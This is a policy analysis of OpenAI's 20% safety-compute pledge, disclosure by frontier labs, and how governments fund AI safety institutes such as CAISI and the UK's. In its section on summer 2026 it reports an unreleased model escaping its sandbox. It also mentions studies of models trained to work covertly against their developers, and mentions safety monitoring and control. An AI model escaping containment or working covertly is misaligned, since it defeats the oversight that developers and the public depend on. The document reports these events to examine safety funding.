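Five US senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking if so, and what the actual percentage was if not.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold its promise to devote 20% of its compute to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The senators had asked for a percentage only if OpenAI was not going to keep the promise, so he did not have to give one.

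The next day Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its compute "to safety efforts across the entire company", according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. He presented this as what the company had said the previous July. He was right that the original pledge did not reserve the compute for one team, since it expected many teams to contribute. But unlike Altman's post, the pledge reserved the compute for superintelligence alignment and listed the company's other safety work separately.

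The change in wording greatly affects how much compute counts towards the pledge. Suppose a developer uses 15% of the relevant compute to test and filter its current products and 2% to study how to control superintelligent systems. Only the 2% counts towards the promised 20% under the 2023 wording, but all 17% counts under Altman's, and the developer could probably reach 20% by relabelling other work.

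His post also omitted the date for measuring OpenAI's compute. A reader could take "the computing resources" to mean everything OpenAI had in August 2024, which would have made the promise much larger even as its purpose became much looser. The senators' letter had also omitted the date.

### Figures from 2026

In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, four people who had worked on or closely with OpenAI's Superalignment team said it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

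The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. According to the passage in *OpenAI #16*, Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If so, much of the benefit to OpenAI came when it announced the pledge, before it had provided any chips.

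The two investigations support each other, but the New Yorker's four sources could be among the half dozen people who spoke to Fortune, so they shouldn't be counted as ten independent witnesses. Fortune's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. That is a good reason, but it prevents readers from judging how much each source was in a position to know.

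| Claim | Evidence | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pledged 20% of its July 2023 compute | Its own announcement | Says that the pledge covered safety work across the company |
| The team was sometimes short of compute | Leike, on the record | Did not comment to Fortune |
| The team never got close to 20% | About six unnamed people, in Fortune | Did not comment to Fortune, then told senators it was upholding the pledge |
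| The team got 1–2% | Four unnamed people, in the New Yorker | Has said that it upholds the wider pledge |
| OpenAI kept better chips for profitable work | The researchers' belief, in the New Yorker | Disputes it |

Even if the 1–2% figure is exact, it does not prove that OpenAI broke the literal terms of its promise. The four years run until July 2027, and a developer that planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year might give 1% in the first. It is also unclear which total the percentage refers to. If the sources meant 2% of the compute OpenAI had when the team closed, and that compute had grown at Epoch's rate, the team's share would be about 4% of the July 2023 stock, not far below 5% a year.

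I'm not convinced that OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute later, though. An executive with that plan could have told Leike so, but according to the New Yorker, Murati told him something quite different. In the first of the four years, OpenAI also closed the team it had called its main research bet. Mowshowitz considers the promise massively broken. That seems right for the promise as most people understood it, but OpenAI's records could still show that other teams did more superintelligence alignment work than anyone outside knows.

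Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI might have made those records public. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, claimed that its leaders had abandoned its charitable mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the trial in May 2026 that the company had become less focused on research and more focused on products, according to the Piedmont Exedra, a local newspaper. She gave no figure for the Superalignment team's compute. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial products needed huge amounts of compute but said that the mission did not necessarily need them.

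Campbell's account also differs from Fortune's on when the Superalignment team closed. She testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that it would close, about seven months after Fortune reported that it already had. She may have been thinking of the remnants of the team, or the newspaper may have merged two events. The jury sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported, and Musk said he would appeal. The case was about the charity's mission, so the verdict does not establish whether OpenAI kept its compute pledge.

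### What an outsider would have needed

OpenAI's pledge fully specified only two of the five things a fixed-share rule must specify, the percentage and who had to comply. It gave a date for the compute the percentage applied to but didn't define what that compute included. It also stated a purpose, which OpenAI later interpreted much more broadly, and didn't assign anyone to check compliance.

An auditor would first have needed an inventory of OpenAI's compute as of 5 July 2023. The word "secured" could cover chips already running, chips on order, or capacity that a cloud provider such as Microsoft had promised for later. A company with 50,000 chips in use and 150,000 on order would have to set aside 10,000 if only the chips in use counted, and 40,000 if those on order counted too.

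The auditor would also have needed a better unit than the number of chips, such as the number of operations performed or the price of renting equivalent capacity. If the team had 2% of the chips, and each did a third as much work as the company's other chips, the team's share of the computing would be only about 0.7%.

The auditor could then have compared the inventory with what the team received. OpenAI already produced most of the evidence needed, because it set budgets every quarter and managers decided on each flex request. With those records and an agreed timetable, the auditor could have spotted a shortfall within three months. It would have been harder to search the job logs for superintelligence alignment work on other teams and establish how much of it those teams were already doing before the pledge.

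### What the other companies disclose

Since October 2023, no frontier developer is known to have adopted the one-third share the scientists proposed, or any other fixed share. None is known to regularly publish how much money or compute it gives to safety research. Even Anthropic's share-sale filing does not separate safety research from capabilities research.

The most systematic comparison is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025), eight experts graded companies on 35 indicators for the December 2025 edition, using public material and the companies' survey answers. OpenAI and Anthropic got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−.

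These grades are a poor substitute for budgets. They combine research with other matters such as risk assessment and information sharing, and a company that publishes little could score badly even if it spent heavily. This caution applies especially to the Chinese companies, whose low grades are almost no guide to how many people or chips they assign to safety. The institute was more specific about Meta and xAI, writing that they had "not presented evidence that they invest more than minimally in safety research". Either company could address this lack of evidence by publishing a figure.

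The better-graded companies replied in general terms. OpenAI told the newspaper that it invests "heavily" in frontier safety research. Google DeepMind said that it continues to innovate on safety and governance "at pace with capabilities". The second statement compares safety with capabilities but gives no figure for either, so a company could truthfully make it whether it spent 2% or 30% of its research budget on safety.

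### Moves after the incidents of summer 2026

In August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox (an isolated testing environment), OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and shifted resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

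The pause lasted two weeks, or less than 4% of a year. Even if OpenAI had given safety researchers every chip that the pause freed, they would have gained less than 4% of those chips' annual compute, and only once. A fixed share would have to continue after training resumed.

The same month, OpenAI put the compute overhead of new safety monitoring at about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The number matches the 2023 pledge by coincidence, but it measures compute added to a job rather than a share of the total. If a job needs 100 chips and monitoring adds 20, monitoring takes 20 of 120 chips, or 16.7% of the total. Monitoring compute grows in proportion to use, but it goes to watching models rather than to research on controlling better ones.

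Under Altman's 2024 wording, however, monitoring would clearly count as a safety effort. If the monitoring overhead applied to all of OpenAI's computing, it would bring the company most of the way to 20% without any research experiments. A share meant for research would have to exclude monitoring, just as it would exclude running content filters.

Anthropic's transfer of about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work was also a one-off move. At the invented cost used earlier, $0.5 million to $2 million a person including compute, they would cost $75 million to $300 million a year, or 0.6% to 2.4% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. Much of the work might not count as safety research, especially any that just keeps the service running. A transfer like this doesn't oblige the company to assign more people as it grows, or stop it from moving them back.

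The heads of the leading American laboratories came closest to a joint commitment in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that laboratories adopt common safety standards, give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and coordinate internationally on the pace of progress. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay. None of these proposals sets a minimum for safety spending. The White House Accord, a 308-word voluntary text, was signed the same month. According to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, it calls for laboratories to follow safety protocols and set up internal monitoring teams. Its reported terms don't include a minimum for safety spending either.

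Outside evaluators could still make a future pledge easier to check. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, these evaluators can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and question the researchers responsible. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

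The assessors will first examine alignment and safeguards. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study questions such as whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers. Apollo will not check how much compute safety teams receive, although an assessor with access to the quarterly budgets could.

Apollo's terms for publication would matter as much as its access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The Superalignment team's shortage of chips became public because employees talked. Under these terms, an assessor who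 heard the same complaint would need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence, such as the budget, before reporting it.

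## Whether any government has adopted a share

No government appears to have required that a fixed share of AI research money go to safety, either in its own budget or in companies' budgets. Several have set up institutes to test AI models, but they fund them with set amounts rather than a share of research spending. In the United States, members of Congress have argued about how large that amount should be. One member has introduced a bill to reserve a tenth of certain AI research awards for a group of colleges, whether or not they work on safety.

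The finding that no government has adopted a share is better supported for some governments than for others. For the United States, it rests on bill texts, committee records and news coverage up to December 2026, although only one news search was specifically for a required safety share. For the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, it rests almost entirely on documents from a 2023 summit, and later budgets were not checked. China's budgets were not checked either, so the finding for China is little better than a guess.

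| Government | Safety share adopted | What it funded or promised instead | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None found | $10 million a year for a testing centre | 0.3% of federal AI research, for the centre alone |
| United Kingdom | None found | About £66 million a year for an institute, and a research fund of over £15 million | No official total found to divide by |
| Canada | None found | A safety institute, at a reported C$50 million | About 2%, unconfirmed |
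| European Union | None found | General support for testing | Unknown |
| Japan, South Korea, Singapore | None found | General support for testing | Unknown |
| China | Not checked | Not checked | Unknown |

### The Bletchley statement

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the official text closest to the scientists' requests. It appeared on 2 November 2023, nine days after the paper by Bengio and colleagues and two days after the IDAIS statement. The Bletchley Park summit ended that day with an agreement on testing advanced AI models. The text lists ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as participants. The governments plan, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in public capacity for testing and other safety research.

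That commitment sets no sum, percentage or date. A government could meet it by spending very little, or cite its circumstances to justify spending nothing. It also covers only public money, although the scientists had asked companies to reserve a third as well. The participants agreed that developers were responsible for testing their models and finding technical ways to reduce the risks, but not that they should spend any particular amount on this work.

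The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), a press release from the same day, recast the plan as a "shared ambition to invest" and dropped the condition about circumstances. It also quotes Bengio, who complained of "not nearly enough investment into protecting the public", whether through safety research or governance, but did not repeat the one-third figure there.

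The missing number is weak evidence that governments had considered a one-third share and rejected it. Nine days is far too short for a finance ministry to agree to a new spending rule, and neither document records any discussion of a percentage. Governments' later actions are more informative, because they have since had about three annual budgets in which to adopt a share.

### No line for safety in the US research budget

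US officials cannot look up whether the federal government already spends a third of its AI research money on safety. Agencies report their computing research under budget categories called program component areas, which include one for AI but none for safety. The National Science and Technology Council treats safety and security as one of nine research strategies, but its summary of agencies' work gives no spending figures.

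Reporting a sum for each strategy would not solve the problem, because some projects contribute to several strategies. A project on testing standards could count under both safety and measurement, and the nine sums would add up to more than the total. The published totals also leave out classified work, so classified military research on AI failures would be missing from both the safety spending and the base. Before Congress could enforce a share, it would have to create a new category and tell agencies how to divide mixed projects between the new and old categories.

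One line in President Biden's budget request for fiscal 2025 shows how much those instructions would matter. He asked for $455 million for the Energy Department, both to advance AI for science and to make AI safer and more secure, according to Mondaq's *AI Provisions In Biden's FY 2025 Budget Proposal*. The money would have paid for more powerful computers, AI test beds, and tools to check whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. Almost anyone would count those tools as safety research, but the computers could serve any purpose. Against a federal total of about $3.3 billion, an official could claim a safety share of nearly 14% from this line alone by counting the whole request, or 1.4% by counting a tenth of it.

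### How much to give the testing centre

The American debate about funding has mostly concerned one body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly called the AI Safety Institute. This small part of the Commerce Department tests advanced models and develops voluntary standards. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

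Several bills would give CAISI a basis in law, but they differ on its funding. Ted Lieu's bill, the U.S. Congress' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), would authorise $10 million for fiscal 2027, the same as its current funding. He introduced it on 27 April with three Democratic co-sponsors and one Republican, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page *American Leadership in AI Act of 2026* (2026). H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed $100 million a year in a much broader draft, the U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which he released the same month with the Democrat Lori Trahan.

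Policy groups have asked for similar amounts. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year and notes that the America First Policy Institute suggested $50 million to $100 million. The table compares each sum with the $3.3 billion the US federal government spends on AI research.

| Funding or proposal | Sum for CAISI, per year | Compared with $3.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 funding | $10 million | 0.3% |
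| American Leadership in AI Act | $10 million | 0.3% |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 0.6% |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | 1.5–3.0% |
| Institute for Progress | At least $84 million | At least 2.5% |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | 3.0% |

These figures omit safety research funded by other agencies and include some CAISI work that is not research, so they are not estimates of the share that the US government spends on safety. But even the largest proposal is less than a tenth of the $1.1 billion that a one-third share would require. Adding the National Science Foundation's grants for trustworthy AI, which on a broad definition were perhaps $80 million to $120 million a year before 2023, would bring the total to about 6%.

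The sums in the bills are also only authorisations, and Congress must provide the money in a separate appropriations law. A bill that authorises $100 million could therefore pass and leave CAISI with $10 million.

### Why the proposals name sums

The reasons on record for these figures are the work CAISI has to do and the staff it has to hire. At a House hearing in July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". According to FedScoop, he said that people able to test advanced models could easily earn more in private companies, and that he wanted to attract some of them for limited tours of duty. The Institute for Progress links its $84 million to a staff of 184, or about $457,000 a person for all costs. It calls this a minimum and considers the centre's independence and access to senior officials more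 important than its size.

Obernolte told the same hearing that CAISI would probably need closer to $100 million a year. A month earlier he had offered an amendment to put that figure into H.R. 9363, but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. The House Science Committee's record of the meeting lists amendments that gave CAISI more work, including research on interpretability and assessments of AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Those amendments passed by voice vote, but the authorised sum stayed at $20 million.

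Nobody is reported to have raised a percentage in these exchanges, so they are not evidence that Congress considered and rejected one. They do suggest why a legislator would start with a sum. Obernolte was trying to work out how many experts a particular office needed, and he could not have done that from a figure such as a third of federal AI research.

The usual argument that a percentage grows automatically is also weaker here than for companies. CAISI's funding did not change for three years while the models it tests became far more capable. But a fixed percentage of federal AI research spending would have barely grown either, because that spending has levelled out. To keep pace, the centre's budget would need to be a share of something that grows with the industry, such as frontier developers' research spending.

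The Great American AI Act draft contains a small step in that direction. It would let CAISI charge fees to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and to the private auditors it licenses. The fees could only recover the centre's costs. If five developers split a $100 million bill equally, each would pay $20 million, or 0.3% of the hypothetical developer's $6 billion research budget. The fees would depend on the cost of supervision rather than the size of research budgets, and none of the money would have to fund safety research.

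Obernolte and Trahan released the draft to collect comments before formally introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). They later introduced a bill covering the part on audits and transparency (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Under the draft's version of that part, a large developer must publish how it identifies catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release them. It does not have to disclose its safety spending in that document or in the report it publishes with each new model. A regulator could therefore judge a company's procedures in some detail without learning what share of its research budget supports them.

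A Senate bill from February 2026, the U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would also establish CAISI in law. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored it. The centre's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices, not to tell them how to divide their budgets.

### Moving resources when the danger rises

The Institute for Progress comes closest to proposing a share in its advice on automated AI research, meaning AI systems that improve AI with little human help. It wants CAISI to write guidelines on managing the risks, and suggests that they could cover how to divide resources between capabilities research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. It does not suggest a ratio. It also does not ask companies to commit to any particular guidelines, because it thinks most of the benefit comes from planning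 ahead.

Experts would first set thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. If a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute elsewhere. This reallocation would begin only after a warning sign, whereas a fixed share applies every year. Waiting for the sign avoids forcing a company to spend on safety before there are enough good projects, but safety research takes time, and a developer that starts after crossing the threshold may be starting late.

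The resources also do not have to go to safety. The Institute for Progress would accept moving them to serving customers and building new applications, as well as to making models safer or improving public defences. If a developer moved 10,000 chips from dangerous automated research to its chatbot, it would slow the dangerous work, which is the policy's aim, but add no safety experiments.

The institute also wants companies to publish how they divide their compute between training, other research and serving customers, but it opposes making this a legal requirement. The breakdown would give outsiders a much better base for calculating a safety share than anything frontier developers now publish. It would still not reveal the share itself, because safety and capabilities experiments could both be counted as training.

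### Research grants and prizes

Congress has also considered paying for safety research directly. In December 2025, Kevin Kiley of California introduced H.R. 6402, *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025). He and a colleague from Texas had introduced an earlier bill of the same title (2023) two days after the scientists first asked for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety.

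The 2025 bill describes safety research as "urgently needed" but does not specify a sum or a percentage. It would instead have the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government on science, design a grant programme. Within a year the academy would have to identify the areas that need more research, propose how to judge whether grants had worked, and send Congress a budget based on the number of grants it expected to award.

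A fixed share works in the opposite order, because the funder sets the amount first and then looks for projects. Kiley's approach should match money to projects better, but it is slower, since Congress would not know the cost for up to a year and would then have to find the money. The bill has not reached that stage. According to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, the last action on it was its referral to a committee on the day Kiley introduced it.

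Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a more specific bill that same day. Under the U.S. Congress' *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), the Department of Homeland Security would run prize competitions in interpretability and in making models resist attacks designed to produce wrong or harmful answers. The bill authorises $10 million for fiscal 2026 to 2030, an average of $2 million a year.

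The sums are tiny, but the wording could help someone writing a share into law. Kiley's bill leaves the academy to define "safe AI". Hassan and Banks define each of their two fields in a sentence, and the Great American AI Act draft contains similar definitions. A legislator could combine such definitions into a narrow definition of safety research. Ordinary chatbot training would be harder to relabel as interpretability than as "safety", although this definition would leave out useful work in neither field.

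### A tenth for historically Black colleges

A bill in the U.S. Congress would reserve a share of some federal AI research awards for certain universities. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the *HBCU AI Research Leadership Act* (H.R. 7826) in March 2026. It would require agencies to direct "not less than ten percent" of awards under the National AI Research Institutes, a federal programme that funds research centres at universities, to historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs). These were founded mainly to educate Black Americans at a time when many other colleges excluded them.

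Whether money counts toward the share depends on who receives it. An HBCU could spend its award on making models more capable, making them safer or using them to forecast crop yields, and all of it would count. The federal set-aside for small companies works in much the same way.

Rep. Foushee justifies the bill as a way to close long-standing gaps in research funding, train more AI workers and bring jobs to communities that earlier federal investments left out (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Rep. Foushee Announces Legislation to Close AI Research Funding Gaps*, 2026). These are reasons to give HBCUs more money, but like the scientists' reasons for a third, they do not determine the percentage.

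Compliance is also easier to check than it would be for a share reserved for a purpose, because the bill uses a definition from an existing education law and an official can look up whether a college qualifies.

Even so, the bill's text reserves a tenth of the financial assistance for HBCUs, while the press release describes a tenth of the institutes. Suppose the programme spends $400 million on 20 institutes, and HBCUs run two of them on $10 million each. HBCUs would then have a tenth of the institutes but only a twentieth of the money, which would satisfy the press release but not the bill.

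Partnerships could allow something like relabelling. An HBCU may apply together with other universities, and the bill sets no minimum for the HBCU's share of the award. A large research university could add an HBCU as a partner, keep most of the money, and perhaps still help an agency reach its 10%. The bill also lacks the genome statute's exception for years with too few good applications, and it does not require agencies to report whether they have complied.

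The bill had two Democratic co-sponsors and had not advanced past introduction by June 2026, according to AIP's *HBCU Artificial Intelligence Research Leadership Act of 2026* (2026). It shows that a member of Congress can propose a percentage for AI research without anyone treating that form of proposal as strange. It is not evidence of support for a safety share, which would benefit and disadvantage different groups.

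### The White House, California and the next Congress

The White House Accord, which the heads of several leading AI companies signed in Washington in September 2026, has no reported minimum for safety spending. The accord isn't legally binding, but it could still have included a percentage, as OpenAI's voluntary 2023 pledge did. The administration has provided few details of how the accord will work. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law", according to the Associated Press.

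The accord fits the administration's wider policy. On the first day of his second term, President Trump repealed Biden's order on AI risks, and his administration later cancelled a requirement for developers to share safety test results with the government. The administration was therefore unlikely to require developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, which would cost them much more than reporting test results.

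One American proposal would require companies to spend a set percentage on safety. KALW, a San Francisco radio station, described it in October 2026 in a story about a planned California bill. The proposal is the closest the United States has come to a legal minimum, but it is still far from being law.

California would also face opposition from Washington. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI regulation, on the grounds that a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry. The draft Great American AI Act has a section on the "federalization" of state laws regulating AI model development. A state law governing how developers spend their research budgets would be an obvious target for either.

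The elections of November 2026 may have improved the prospects for federal legislation. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects Democrats to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. The measures he considers popular in both parties include protecting models from theft, tightening controls on chip exports, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents, but not reserving a share of research budgets for safety.

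Wiblin also suggests using must-pass legislation, bills that Congress cannot easily let fail. This would suit a set-aside of public money better than a rule for companies. The first set-aside for research on the ethics of genetics came through funding legislation, and an appropriations bill could attach a similar condition to federal AI grants. Requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety would be a much larger intervention and would probably need its own law.

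### The United Kingdom

The UK also funds an institution, on a larger scale than the United States does. Its government launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to an opinion article in Mint, the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025. At its annual budget of about £66 million, that would last just over three and a half years.

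No official total for British public spending on AI research was found, so the share this represents is hard to calculate. If the government spends more than £198 million a year on AI research, the institute alone does not bring safety's share to a third, even if its whole £66 million counts as safety research.

The institute also leads the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the project in July 2025 with "over £15 million" in backing. Researchers can apply for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services offers up to £5 million of computing credits. Private investors may also put venture capital into companies working on alignment.

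The partners include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the research funder CIFAR, two British public research funders, Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic. The announcement does not specify how much each one contributed, so the £15 million can't simply be counted as British public spending. Computing credits also complicate the calculation, because supplying the computing probably costs Amazon less than the credits' price in pounds.

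Grants from the Alignment Project to university researchers would count towards the government's share under the 2023 IDAIS request, but work by the institute's own staff would not. The project also resembles the independent funds that the IDAIS scientists proposed in 2024, but it is much smaller, and nobody has promised that it will grow towards a third of any AI research budget.

At the launch, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, described alignment as one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time", the same complaint that Bengio and colleagues made. The government responded by committing a sum of money, rather than a share of a budget, and invited other funders to contribute.

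### Canada

Canada offers the simplest example of an implied share. The figures usually given for its 2024 AI package are about C$2.4 billion in total and about C$50 million for a safety institute. If they are right, safety received:

C$50 million / C$2,400 million = 2.1%

A third would have been C$800 million, or 16 times as much.

These figures still need checking against Canada's budget documents. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, which covers cooperation between the two countries' institutes, contains no sums. The 2% results from two separate spending decisions, and no rule would increase the institute's funding if Canada's AI package grew.

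Here too, the share depends on the base. If C$2 billion of the package were for computing infrastructure, C$50 million would be 12.5% of the remaining C$400 million. The share would also change if the two sums covered different numbers of years. A package can also include help for companies that want to use AI, which is not research, so even the 2% isn't strictly comparable with a third of a research budget.

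Some of the support for Canada's institute would not appear in the Canadian budget. Under the joint statement, the British institute agreed to share its priority access to a national AI computing facility for work the two institutes do together. The countries also planned to exchange staff. For a small institute, time on a large computer may be worth more than a modest grant.

### The European Union, Asia and the limits of the search

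For the remaining governments, the record is mainly what their leaders said at Bletchley. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, wanted a "well-resourced and independent scientific community" as one of four foundations for governing AI, but did not say what level of resources would be enough. France promised to mobilise people and money "already active" on AI safety, including European testing facilities and a French programme called Confiance.ai, so this did not necessarily mean additional spending. Germany said only that it was interested in the new British institute and would explore working with it.

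None of the statements by Singapore, Japan and South Korea mentions a percentage. Singapore went further than most and agreed to work with the UK to build tools for evaluating frontier models. Its minister, Josephine Teo, accepted that governments should develop the ability to test such systems. Japan welcomed the British institute, and South Korea agreed to co-host the next summit.

They are also three years old, and any of these governments could have adopted a safety share since then, perhaps as a condition in one research programme. A law that required large companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety would be hard to miss, because the companies would object publicly. A rule that a Japanese or Korean funding agency must spend 5% of its AI grants on reliability would be much easier to miss, especially if it were documented only in Japanese or Korean. The conclusion that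 no government has adopted a share is therefore fairly strong for company budgets and weaker for public research funding.

The Bletchley testing statement does not list China among its governments. Several leading Chinese scientists signed the one-third requests, but that doesn't show what the Chinese government spends. A Chinese ministry's research plan could include a safety share, which would be particularly easy for outsiders to overlook.

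The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its official AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth. If those guidelines covered how resources are divided between capabilities and safety, they could lead to an international fixed share. Each government would then want proof that the other's companies were meeting it. The institute says such agreements would probably require better verification, since each side could gain by secretly breaking them.
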